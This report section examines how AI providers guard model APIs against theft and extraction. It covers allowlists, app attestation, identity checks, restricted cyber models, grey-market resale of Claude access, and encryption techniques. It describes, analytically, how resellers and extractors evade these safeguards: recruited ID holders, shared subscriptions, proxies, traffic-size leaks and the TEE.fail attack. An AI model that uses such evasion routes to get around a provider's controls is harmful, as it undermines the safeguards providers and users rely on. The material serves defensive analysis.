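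Cancelling a certificate is harder than cancelling an API key. Certificate authorities normally publish a list of revoked certificates or answer queries about individual ones, but OpenAI checks neither. If a company loses a laptop that holds both a certificate and an API key, the fastest response is to revoke the key, because OpenAI doesn't accept a certificate alone. The company can then change its filter to exclude the laptop's name. It can also replace the root certificate, but then every other machine needs a new certificate. This is less urgent if certificates expire after a few days.

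OpenAI's *Configure workload identity federation with X.509 certificates (beta)* describes a beta programme in which software uses a certificate instead of an API key to obtain access tokens. If the laptop uses this method, the shop has no API key to revoke. Anyone who has the private key can keep getting new tokens, so the shop has to block the certificate or delete the rule that maps it to a service account.

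### Apps

Phones rarely keep the same IP address, so an IP allowlist doesn't suit a mobile app that calls a model directly. The provider needs another way to recognise the app.

Google Cloud's *Adding restrictions to API keys* describes a simple allowlist for apps. For an Android app, the customer lists the package name and the fingerprint (a hash) of the certificate that the developer uses to sign the app. For an iPhone app, the customer lists the bundle ID, the name that identifies the app to Apple. These restrictions do little to stop a thief from using a stolen key. The app sends its name and fingerprint as headers, and both are in the package that every user downloads, so a thief can copy them into a script.

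With attestation, the maker of the device or operating system vouches for the app. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) describes Apple's version:

1. The app asks the device to create a private and a public key. The private key stays in the Secure Enclave, a protected part of Apple's chips.
2. The server sends the app a challenge.
3. The device sends Apple data about its hardware and state. Apple checks the data and returns a signed statement, the attestation.
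4. The server checks Apple's signature and confirms that the statement contains its own challenge and the right app identifier, which combines the developer's team ID with the bundle ID. It then stores the public key.
5. For later requests, the device signs a new challenge with the private key, without contacting Apple. The signed data includes a counter, and the server accepts only higher values than the last, so a thief can't reuse a copied request.

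If someone modifies the app, they have to sign it again before it will run. They don't have the developer's signing key, so the statement shows a different team ID. Since iOS 27, the statement also shows the app's version and whether the app came from the App Store or a test programme. With macOS 27, Apple extended App Attest to Macs, where the server can also tell whether the owner has switched off System Integrity Protection, which stops programs from changing protected parts of the system.

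Anthropic's *App Attest for iOS and macOS apps* describes a beta feature that accepts this evidence instead of an API key. Anthropic checks the attestation and gives the app a one-hour token that works only with the Messages API, the interface for sending questions to Claude. Anthropic bills the developer for requests made with the token. The app contains no key, and the developer doesn't have to run a proxy. The feature doesn't cover Claude on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds.

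Android's equivalent is Google's Play Integrity. The app asks Google Play for a verdict on a particular request, and the developer's server has Google decrypt and verify it. The verdict covers the request, the app's package name and signing certificate, whether Google Play recognises this version of the app, and whether the device passes Google's checks. It can also show whether the user got the app from Google Play. A script can't forge the verdict, though it can forge a package name in a header. The developer still needs a server to read the verdict, and that server can also hold the API key.

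An attestation verifies the app and the device, but not the person using them or the questions they send. Anthropic's tokens contain no information about the user. Someone who wants to extract the model can install the genuine app on a genuine phone and automate the typing. Apple also warns that a compromised device could pass its checks and then obtain attestations for modified apps on other devices. To help developers notice this, Apple estimates how many keys a device has attested for an app in the past 30 days. Honest users also raise the count when they reinstall the app, so Apple advises developers not to block anyone based on the count alone.

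The one-hour token is another possible weakness. A phone's owner may be able to copy it from the app's traffic. If it works on other machines, as an ordinary bearer credential does, the owner has up to an hour to send questions that the app would never send, and the developer pays for them. Anthropic leaves per-user limits to the app, which can't enforce them when the token is used on another machine. The developer can revoke the app's registration, but can't undo this, and every user is cut off until the developer registers the app again.

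### Who writes the list

The table compares the allowlists that these companies document for their model APIs.

| Allowlist | Offered by | What a thief who has the API key also needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IP addresses | OpenAI, Anthropic (beta), Google | A machine that shares a listed address |
| Private endpoint, with public access off | Microsoft's Azure | Access to the customer's private network |
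| Websites | Google | One forged header |
| Client certificates | OpenAI, xAI (on request) | The private key, or control of a machine that has it |
| App name and fingerprint | Google | Values that anyone can read in the app |
| App attestation | Anthropic (beta) | The app has no API key; a thief needs a device that passes Apple's checks |

Google's website and app restrictions may not be available for Gemini much longer. Google Cloud allows only IP restrictions on keys that belong to a service account, as Gemini's new auth keys do. Customers would lose little, because callers can easily fake the website or app that the other restrictions check.

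Google's use of the word "restricted" can also mislead customers. Since June 2026, the Gemini API has rejected unrestricted keys, but a key counts as restricted if its owner has limited it to the Gemini API. That limit doesn't affect where people can use the key, so a thief can still use it from any address unless the customer adds an IP restriction.

Most allowlists protect the customer against theft, and the customer decides what goes on them. Resellers of stolen keys usually send requests from their own gateways, so an IP allowlist would make most of those keys useless to them. Thieves who have broken into the victim's cloud account are harder to stop, because they may be able to send requests from a listed address or change the list. OpenAI's allowlist doesn't cover logins to the console, so someone who takes over an owner's account can add an address and use it within about 15 minutes.

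Customer-written allowlists don't protect the provider from a customer who is extracting the model, because that customer can leave the list empty or fill it with the servers that run the extraction. Mutual TLS doesn't change this, since the attacker can issue as many certificates as they want.

Sometimes a network's owner writes the allowlist. Anthropic's *Enforce network level access control with tenant restrictions* explains how an employer can limit which Claude accounts people use at work. The company's proxy decrypts outgoing traffic and adds a header with the IDs of the permitted organisations, and Anthropic returns a 403 error for any other account. This stops an employee from sending company documents to a personal Claude account over the office network, but not over a phone's mobile connection. It also doesn't affect an extractor on another network, because the employer controls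 only its own.

An allowlist restricts the account holder only if the provider imposes it, as with country restrictions. A provider could also require customers to register fixed IP addresses before they use its best models. A network of accounts that constantly changes addresses would then have to settle on a fixed set, which would make it easier for the provider to notice accounts that share servers. But the network could rent a separate server for each group of accounts, and many small customers with no fixed address would have to pay for one or lose access.

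## Approved users: identity checks, regional limits and restricted models

A customer who is copying a model has a valid key, both login factors and a permitted address. To stop them, the provider has to refuse them an account, withhold certain models, or close their account and keep them from opening another. Each of these measures depends on knowing who the customer is.

### From an email address to a company register

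The simplest check is a link sent by email, which shows only that the applicant can read the mailbox. Anyone who owns a web domain can create thousands of mailboxes on it. A code sent to a phone makes it harder to open accounts in bulk.

The first six to eight digits of a payment card identify the bank that issued it, and usually the country. The provider can also see when many accounts pay with the same card. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) mentions shared payment methods across the accounts that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used for distillation. A careful attacker avoids this link by giving each account its own virtual, prepaid or stolen card.

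Stronger checks use a passport or another government ID. OpenAI and Anthropic both use a company called Persona for this. Software for checking documents typically begins by testing whether the document is consistent with itself. The machine-readable lines of a passport, for example, contain check digits. To calculate one, the software turns letters into numbers (A is 10, Z is 35), multiplies the characters by 7, 3 and 1 in turn, adds up the results and keeps the last digit. For the specimen passport number L898902C3, the calculation is:

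```
character    L    8    9    8    9    0    2    C    3
value       21    8    9    8    9    0    2   12    3
weight       7    3    1    7    3    1    7    3    1
product    147   24    9   56   27    0   14   36    3

sum = 316, so the check digit is 6
```

If the camera misreads the first 8 as a 3, the sum falls to 301 and the check digit no longer matches. But the formula is public, so a forger can calculate a matching digit. The software therefore also looks for signs of editing and compares the photo with a live selfie. It converts each face into a list of numbers, called a template, and accepts the pair if the two lists are close enough.

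To verify a company, the provider compares its name, address and registration number with an official register. This confirms that the company exists, but not that the applicant is authorized to act for it. In many countries, anyone can also set up a genuine company quickly and cheaply.

Some providers also ask what the applicant wants to do with the model. This is the only one of these checks that concerns the queries themselves, and the answer is the hardest to verify. A reviewer would question a furniture shop that asked for capacity to run ten million mathematics questions, but a front company could make the same request seem more plausible by calling itself a tutoring service.

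### OpenAI's organisation verification

OpenAI introduced verification for API customers in April 2025 as a condition for using its advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes how it worked in late 2026:

1. Someone signs in to the organisation that OpenAI has asked to verify, and follows the prompt. OpenAI may require a business check, an identity check or both.
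2. For the business check, the applicant enters the organisation's legal name exactly as it appears in official records, its address and its activities or intended use of OpenAI. OpenAI may also request a tax or registration number, official documents and proof that the applicant may act for the organisation.
3. OpenAI may compare these details with registration or tax records, verify the documents and screen the organisation for compliance and other risks. It then approves the application, declines it or asks for more information.
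4. For the identity check, the applicant photographs an original, physical ID from a supported country and takes a selfie if asked. OpenAI rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital driving licences.
5. If the applicant passes, the organisation can use the product that required the check, though some products need a further review.

Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block people who try to verify more than one. An organisation that fails the check keeps the access it already had. OpenAI doesn't explain individual decisions, and its staff can't override them.

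Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* predicted that the scheme would help OpenAI block developers from hostile countries and tie each developer to a single client organisation. However, the analyst Litan pointed out to IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI verifies the organisation, not each user. Once one employee has shown a passport, colleagues and anyone they give a key to can send requests under the same approval.

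Anthropic began asking some users of its consumer plans for ID and a selfie in April 2026 and added the practice to its privacy policy from 8 July, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. The prompt can appear when a user tries to use certain capabilities or during what Anthropic calls routine integrity checks. Anthropic estimates in *Identity verification on Claude* that the process takes less than five minutes.

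### Restricted models

By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were selling powerful general models to ordinary customers and reserving versions with fewer safeguards for approved customers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. Fable, the general version, has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. Security teams can apply for access to Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program, and biomedical researchers through the Life Sciences Verification Program.

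Because Fable and Mythos share a model, the application process for Mythos does little to protect Anthropic's general capabilities from extraction. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable scores 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. The Chinese laboratories that Anthropic named in February 2026 mainly sought reasoning, coding and tool use. An extractor with those aims would lose very little by querying Fable instead of Mythos. The restriction does prevent extractors from collecting the cybersecurity and biology answers that Fable withholds.

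Anthropic divided its cybersecurity programme into three tiers in October 2026 (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak and has two tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Approved work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws |
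| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack tools |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some general models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, with access to specialised cyber models |

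Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists what applicants must provide. For Defense Access, an individual provides a government ID, and perhaps a selfie, and describes their security work. An organisation adds its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team Access requires evidence of experience. A company's own testing team needs proof of the company's security programme, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. The team must also name its leader, give its approximate size and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

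To qualify, an outside testing firm needs only one item from a list that includes professional accreditations and a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. The credit is probably the easiest for an impostor to earn, since it takes one real discovery. A small firm with nothing from the list must have existed for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show recent work. A new front company would have to wait, although an attacker could buy an old one. Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government.

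Approved customers must also use stronger credentials that are optional for ordinary customers. Until 15 December 2026, a Defense Access workspace may use only API keys that expire within seven days, and after that date it can't use API keys at all. The two higher tiers already require customers to disable API keys in the workspace. They also limit approved users to 75 for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. If an organisation in Anthropic's console exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number comes down.

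OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* starts with an intake form. Persona then emails the company's contact to verify the business, and OpenAI does its own checks before deciding which tier to grant. An owner of the company's API organisation must still enable Daybreak for a project, and the company's software must use a key from that project. Daybreak Red also requires single sign-on. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, the most restricted model in the programme, requires separate approval, and by default its API accepts requests only from allowlisted addresses.

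Individuals can apply only for Daybreak Blue. They must be at least 18 and pay for an eligible plan, and they must set up account security and a hardware key before starting the identity check. OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to get the hardware key, a month later than Biometric Update had reported.

Approval also brings closer monitoring. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days, and the programme normally requires that people be able to review automated safety flags. Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support such reviews, so only customers with an exemption from data retention can use the programme there. Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention either, though a customer can request it separately. Thirty days is enough time to investigate an alert, but a slow extractor may have sent many of their queries before the retained record begins.

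OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict resale, because it would let strangers query the model under an approved customer's name. OpenAI bans the use of Daybreak for outside customers, though TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes an exception for partner companies, which can build the models into their own products. Anthropic approves each outside service separately and doesn't yet accept products in which the customer can prompt the model directly.

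### Countries and owners

Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. To enforce the restriction on access from China, a provider can compare the country of a user's IP address with those of their phone number, payment card and ID. These can differ for innocent reasons, such as when a Parisian with a French phone number, card and ID uses a laptop in a Shanghai hotel. An extractor in Shanghai can also get a French IP address by renting a server in Paris. According to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*, Anthropic can ban accounts that attempt access from unsupported locations.

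A provider also has to decide whether location or nationality matters. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether a Russian ID disqualifies someone wherever they live. OpenAI requires an ID from a supported country, but it accepts residence permits, so an emigrant may qualify with one.

Ownership is harder to check. Anthropic's rule, in force since September 2025, excludes companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a Dubai holding company, which owns 70% of a Singapore start-up. Multiplying the shares gives Beijing only 42% of the start-up, but the Beijing company controls it through majority stakes at both levels. The start-up should therefore be refused, since the rule aims to exclude companies under Chinese control. But Singapore's register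 lists the Dubai company without showing who owns it, so the provider also has to trace ownership in Dubai, where someone may be paid to hold the shares on the real owner's behalf.

In the cases Anthropic has published, it identified the owners after they had used the model. It matched IP addresses, infrastructure and request metadata, and some other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Metadata from one campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. On this evidence, the ownership rule has been more useful as a reason to close accounts than as a barrier at sign-up.

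### The resale market

People a provider has excluded can buy access from someone else. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* summarises an investigation by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab. Qian found proxy services advertising openly on GitHub, Telegram and the shopping site Taobao, some at a tenth of Anthropic's official price. Most people in the trade handle only one or two steps, so the person who opens an account may never meet the person who uses it.

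Besides using stolen cards and credentials, the suppliers keep their costs down by registering accounts in bulk to collect free credit, exploiting corporate discounts, and sharing one $200 Max subscription among dozens of users. Split among 40 people, the subscription comes to $5 each. Sharing works because the subscription has a fixed price and most people don't use their full allowance all the time.

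Discounts for particular groups give resellers a reason to pose as students, researchers or founders. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered 10,000 places on a team plan, with standard places free for a year and larger ones for $15 a month. Anthropic had already tightened verification in February for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it called the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It didn't say what the new checks were. They presumably also delay some honest students and founders, who often lack a company record or a long payment history.

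When Anthropic began to require photo ID and selfies from some users, the suppliers recruited people in lower-income countries to pass the checks in person. Qian compares this with an earlier black market for Worldcoin, a project that identifies people by their irises, in which scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for less than $30. Better forgery detection will not catch these recruits, because their faces and documents are real. The check correctly identifies the recruit, but someone else then uses the account.

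Tom's Hardware concludes from Qian's research that each new control has produced a matching evasion market and hasn't reduced unauthorised access overall. The first claim is well supported, but the second would need an estimate of unauthorised use before and after each control, which the article doesn't give. The low prices don't show that access is still easy to get either, because buyers often don't get the model they paid for. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany audited 17 proxy services and found that access sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a medical test, compared with nearly 84% for Google's own API.

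Several Chinese developers told Qian that cheap access was mainly a way to attract customers, and that the real business was selling the customers' saved conversations as training data. A laboratory that buys this data can avoid every identity check, but some of the "Claude" answers may have come from a cheaper model.

### Whom the checks stop

The main argument for identity checks is that they make bans harder to evade. A banned customer who could otherwise return with a new email address and a new way to pay has to find another person whose identity they can use. If identities cost $30 each, a thousand would cost $30,000, which a large laboratory could easily afford but a student or a small reseller might not. Recruiting people also takes time, and some of them tell others about the arrangement.

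A ban lasts only if someone keeps enough information to recognise the person again. A document number works until the person renews the passport or shows a driving licence instead. Faces change much less, but searching for one in a long list produces errors. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. If the provider compares every applicant with 10,000 banned faces, about 1% of honest applicants will match somebody on the list. Deleting face data quickly protects users' privacy, but the provider can then no longer search it for banned users.

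Privacy is also the most common objection. People can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password. Anthropic replies that the IDs and selfies are held by Persona, not on Anthropic's own systems, and that its contracts limit what its partners may do with them. This leaves less for a thief to find at Anthropic, but a company that checks IDs for many others is itself an attractive target.

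Honest applicants can also fail. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a solo developer in OpenAI's forum reported that a Taiwanese ID in Chinese didn't match an account in English, and that the system then refused a second attempt with a passport. In another post, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user reported losing access after more than a month, applying again on OpenAI's instructions and being found ineligible. These accounts are one-sided and don't show how common such failures are. In its troubleshooting guide, however, OpenAI confirms the technical issue and apologises for an error in its verification process that led it to remove access from some Daybreak Blue accounts. The user's first approval may have been the mistake. Since support staff can't override a result, an applicant whom the software misjudges has few options.

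Critics of the restricted programmes worry more about who decides who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help choose which defenders get the best tools. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme to the "know your customer" checks that banks use against money laundering. Banks identify each customer, learn what is normal for them and examine the riskier ones more closely. Helton can't tell whether Anthropic is acting out of concern for safety or to protect itself from liability.

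Banks keep monitoring accounts after checking a customer's identity, because a customer with valid papers may still launder money. Identity checks at sign-up are likewise most useful against extraction when the provider combines them with query records, for instance to notice that forty accounts verified as students are all sending variations of one prompt.

### Legal duties and legal claims

No general law in the United States or the European Union appears to require companies to check the identity of everyone who buys access to a model API. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, but the proposal concerned rented computing infrastructure, not answers from a finished model. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models without prescribing ID checks for their users. TechRadar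 quotes Anthropic as saying identity verification helps it "comply with legal obligations", a phrase that doesn't specify a law.

Other laws can still make checks necessary in practice. Sanctions forbid American companies to deal with listed people and organisations, so these companies have a strong reason to find out customers' real names. Export controls can apply to a single model. They made Claude Mythos 5 unavailable for a time in 2026, and Anthropic then restored it to a set of US organisations with the government's approval. To comply with such controls, a provider has to know which of its customers may use the model.

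An identity check also helps a provider enforce its contract. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to throttle, suspend or terminate a customer's access without going to court if it merely suspects a violation, but the company needs a defendant to claim damages. OpenAI's contract includes the answers and attestations on its trusted-access form, so a company that lies about its plans breaches the contract as well as the programme's rules. But if the account belongs to someone who was paid a few dollars for a selfie, the ID identifies a person with no money and probably no knowledge of the extraction, while the laboratory that bought the model's answers may never have signed any agreement.

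Under trade-secret law, a buyer can be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that someone obtained the secret improperly. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, and a provider can cite its identity checks as one such measure. The Act also counts misrepresentation as an improper means of obtaining a secret, which could include using a false name or a front company to pass those checks.

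The provider would still have to explain how a model can be secret when its answers are sold to the public, and the Act expressly permits reverse engineering. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a dispute over insurance quotes, a US appeals court held that anyone could look up individual quotes, but that taking millions of them with a bot might be improper. An AI provider could argue that extraction is similar, but the argument would be weaker against an extractor who gave a true name and paid the full price. That customer could still be liable for breaking a contract that forbids training on the answers.

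## Encrypting traffic, model weights and queries

Identity checks and allowlists control who may query a model, while encryption controls who can read the queries, the answers and the weights. Each kind of encryption stops different people from reading this data, but none stops a customer who is copying the model from reading the answers.

| Method | What it hides | From whom | Who can still read it |
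| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TLS | Queries and answers in transit | Eavesdroppers on the network | The customer, the provider and any reseller between them |
| Encrypted storage | Weight files | Someone who copies the disk without the key | Any server that runs the model |
| Confidential computing | Weights, queries and answers in memory | The cloud company and other software on the machine | The protected software; the customer reads the answers |
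| Homomorphic encryption | Queries and answers | The server that runs the model | The customer |
| Multi-party computation | Queries, and in some designs the weights | Each computer that takes part, unless they pool their data | Whoever receives the result |

### What an eavesdropper can still see

TLS hides the API key, the question and the answer from eavesdroppers. Someone watching a customer's network can still see which provider the customer uses, when it makes requests and how much data it exchanges.

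The amount of data reveals the length of each message's contents, because TLS adds a nearly constant number of bytes to it. Many AI services stream their answers, sending each token (a word or part of a word) as soon as the model produces it. Suppose the shop's assistant answers "The table will fit", and each message contains 100 bytes besides the word. The eavesdropper sees messages of 103, 106, 105 and 104 bytes, and so learns the length of each word, including any space before it. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes earlier work in which researchers used a language model to reconstruct plausible sentences from such lengths.

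McDonald and Bar Or tried to identify only the topic of a conversation. They sent 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that accounts for both false alarms and missed cases.

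They also projected that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, an eavesdropper could find 5–20% of those conversations for 17 models without any false alarms. This projection is much less reliable. To find 10% of the conversations and be right about nine out of ten it flags, the classifier would have to raise no more than about one false alarm per 900,000 unrelated conversations, and 11,716 questions are too few to measure such a low rate.

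Providers can pad messages to random lengths, send several tokens together or insert dummy messages. In the tests, each of these defences made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. The leak matters mainly for privacy. Someone trying to extract the model gains little from knowing that a stranger asked about money laundering, and can get complete answers by opening an account.

An API reseller can read every prompt and response, because the customer's TLS connection ends at the reseller's gateway, which opens a second connection to the provider. This lets proxy services save the conversations they sell as training data.

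### Encrypted weight files

A provider can encrypt a model's weights like any other files. A common arrangement uses two keys:

1. The provider encrypts the weights with a random data key.
2. A hardware security module encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves the device. The provider stores the encrypted data key next to the weights.
3. When a server needs to run the model, it proves its identity to the key service, which decrypts the data key and sends it over an encrypted connection.
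4. The server decrypts the weights and loads them into the memory of its GPUs, the chips that run the model.

Encryption makes the weights unusable to a thief who copies the storage, but an attacker who takes over the server in step 4 can still read them. The protection therefore depends on storing the master key separately from the files and limiting which servers and staff can use the key. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* also recommends encrypting weights while they move between machines and keeping them on secure servers instead of local devices.

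With ordinary encryption, step 4 is unavoidable because the GPUs produce each token by multiplying numbers derived from the prompt by the weights. Encrypted weights look like random bytes, so multiplying by them gives nonsense. A model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each therefore leaves about 16 gigabytes of readable data in memory for as long as it runs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists who might read it with enough privileges: the host's operating system, the hypervisor (the program that divides a server into virtual machines), another customer on the same machine, or someone with physical access.

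### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects data from these people while the model runs. On a server with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs, a provider that rents the machine from a cloud company might use it as follows:

1. The Intel processor starts a virtual machine in protected memory. It encrypts this memory with keys that the host's operating system and the hypervisor never receive.
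2. The GPUs start in confidential mode. The hardware encrypts the data that passes between the processor and the GPUs, and between one GPU and another.
3. The processor computes a hash of the software in the virtual machine and signs it. The GPUs add a signed report about themselves. Together these form the attestation.
4. The provider's key service checks the signatures back to Intel and Nvidia and compares the hash with that of the approved software. If everything matches, it releases the key for the weights over a connection that ends inside the virtual machine.
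5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts to answer queries.

If the cloud company changes the software to copy the weights, the hash changes and the key service does not release the key. A provider can use the same method against its own staff. OWASP's *Development-time threats* suggests it for hiding training data and model parameters from engineers, even during use.

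Customers may also want to keep their prompts from the provider. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 defences for AI services and found that customers couldn't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider without its cooperation.

Measurements of the slowdown vary. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that Nvidia's H100 GPU lost 4–8% of its throughput (text processed per second). *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured a loss of 15% with one model and 17.5% with a larger one. (The paper reports 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the confidential result instead of the normal one.) The first token also took 22% and 28% longer to arrive.

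On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard settings. Much of the gap came from how the software sends work to the GPU. Each instruction takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode because it passes through an encrypted channel. In a test with 181 instructions per step, each step took 2.4 times as long as normal. When the software recorded the whole sequence and sent it as one instruction, the step took 4% longer than normal. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the slowdown on the H200 is large for short inputs and small batches, and shrinks as inputs and batches grow.

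These benchmarks measure the protection's overhead but don't test whether it works. Wang and colleagues even ran theirs without Secure Boot, which stops a machine from starting with unapproved software.

In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that breaks the protection of confidential computing with physical access to the server. They connected a device to the server's memory and recorded the encrypted data passing between it and the processor. The processor encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way each time, and the team used these repetitions to recover secret keys, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. With a signing key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine appear protected, and the team used this to defeat Nvidia's GPU protection as well. A remote attacker can't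 do this, but the company that runs the data centre can, and keeping that company out is one of the main purposes of confidential computing.

Attestation shows only which software is running. Approved software with a flaw that lets a caller read the weights will still pass, because its hash is correct.

### Answering a query without reading it

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data that it can't decrypt. The Paillier system is simpler than the schemes used for language models, and a tiny version shows the principle. Suppose a model has two weights, 5 and 1, and computes its answer by multiplying each of the customer's two numbers by its weight and adding the results (a dot product).

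The customer publishes the number 15 and keeps its factors, 3 and 5, secret. (A real system uses a number with more than 600 digits, which nobody else can factor.) To encrypt a number m, the customer picks a random number r, calculates (1 + 15m) × r^15 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 15², or 225. Multiplying two encrypted numbers adds the numbers inside them. Raising an encrypted number to a power multiplies the number inside it by that power.

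```
customer's numbers      2 and 3
customer sends          158 and 28     (using r = 2 and r = 7)

provider's weights      5 and 1
provider calculates     158^5 × 28^1 = 29     (remainder after 225)
provider returns        29

customer decrypts       29^4 = 106            (remainder after 225)
                        (106 - 1) / 15 = 7
                        7 × 4 = 28 = 13       (remainder after 15)

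check                   2 × 5 + 3 × 1 = 13
```

Both fours in the decryption come from the secret factors. The provider has answered the query without learning the 2, the 3 or the 13. (A careful provider would also multiply the result by a fresh encryption of zero. Otherwise the customer, who knows both values of r, could learn something about the weights from the number 29 itself.)

Paillier can multiply an encrypted number by a known weight, but it cannot multiply two encrypted numbers together, which a language model also requires. Recent systems therefore use a scheme called CKKS, which can do both and packs thousands of numbers into each encrypted message. CKKS handles only additions and multiplications, so engineers approximate the model's other functions with polynomials. Each multiplication uses up part of the message's capacity for further calculation. When the capacity runs out,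 the server has to restore it with a slow operation called bootstrapping.

In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) generated text with GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, without decrypting anything along the way. Even after they removed more than 90% of the bootstraps, each new token required 1,072 of them, at about 0.37 seconds each. The choice of each token also had to stay hidden from the server, so the server processed the model's whole vocabulary every time.

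Secure multi-party computation avoids most of this arithmetic by splitting the data between computers. To send the numbers 2 and 3, the customer might give server A the random numbers 57 and 81, and server B the numbers 45 and 22. If everyone counts only the last two digits, 57 + 45 = 02 and 81 + 22 = 03, but neither server can learn anything from its own share. Each server applies the weights:

```
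server A     57 × 5 + 81 × 1 = 366, keeps 66
server B     45 × 5 + 22 × 1 = 247, keeps 47
customer     66 + 47 = 113, keeps 13
```

The servers don't have to communicate for this calculation, but they do for comparisons and other non-linear steps, which adds delay. If the servers pool their shares, they can read the query. In other designs, the customer and the provider hold the shares, so they need no second server.

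For larger models, *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) generated text from an encrypted prompt with Llama-3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sped up the step in which the same model reads the prompt. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) used two servers.

| Source | Method | Model | Task | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kanpak and Unat | Homomorphic | GPT-2 small | Prompt step | 4,630 s on one H100 |
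| Kanpak and Unat | Homomorphic | GPT-2 small | Each generated token | 544 s on one H100 |
| You and colleagues | Homomorphic | Llama-3-8B | Read a 128-token prompt | 94.5 s on one H100, 25.3 s on eight |
| Yu and colleagues | Homomorphic | Llama-3-8B | Generate one token | Under 100 s on a GPU |
| Ma and colleagues | Two servers | GPT-2 | Process 128 tokens | 1.07 s, plus 0.99 s of preparation |

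At the speed Kanpak and Unat reported, a 100-token answer from GPT-2 small takes more than 16 hours. The H100 that Wang and colleagues tested ran a model with 7 billion weights in confidential mode and generated about 1,240 tokens a second across all users. The two-server method is much faster than homomorphic encryption, but each run needs about 12 gigabytes of one-time key material, and the servers exchange almost a gigabyte of data.

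### The customer still receives the answer

In the Paillier example, the provider never shares its weights, but a customer can learn both with two queries. Sending 1 and 0 returns the first weight, 5, and sending 0 and 1 returns the second, 1. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) describes the same attack on any plain linear layer, the part of a model that only multiplies by weights and adds. A full language model has non-linear steps between its layers, so an attacker can't recover the weights this easily and usually trains a copy on the answers instead. Encryption prevents neither method, because the customer has the key to the answers.

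Researchers are open about this limit. *SecDTD* (2026) notes that secure computation doesn't try to hide the result, because someone has to receive it for the system to be useful. *Gecko* (2026) treats the answers as an intended disclosure and acknowledges that ordinary queries may be enough to replicate any prediction API. A provider could hide part of the output, as some do by encrypting the model's reasoning, but the rest still has to be useful enough that customers will pay for it.

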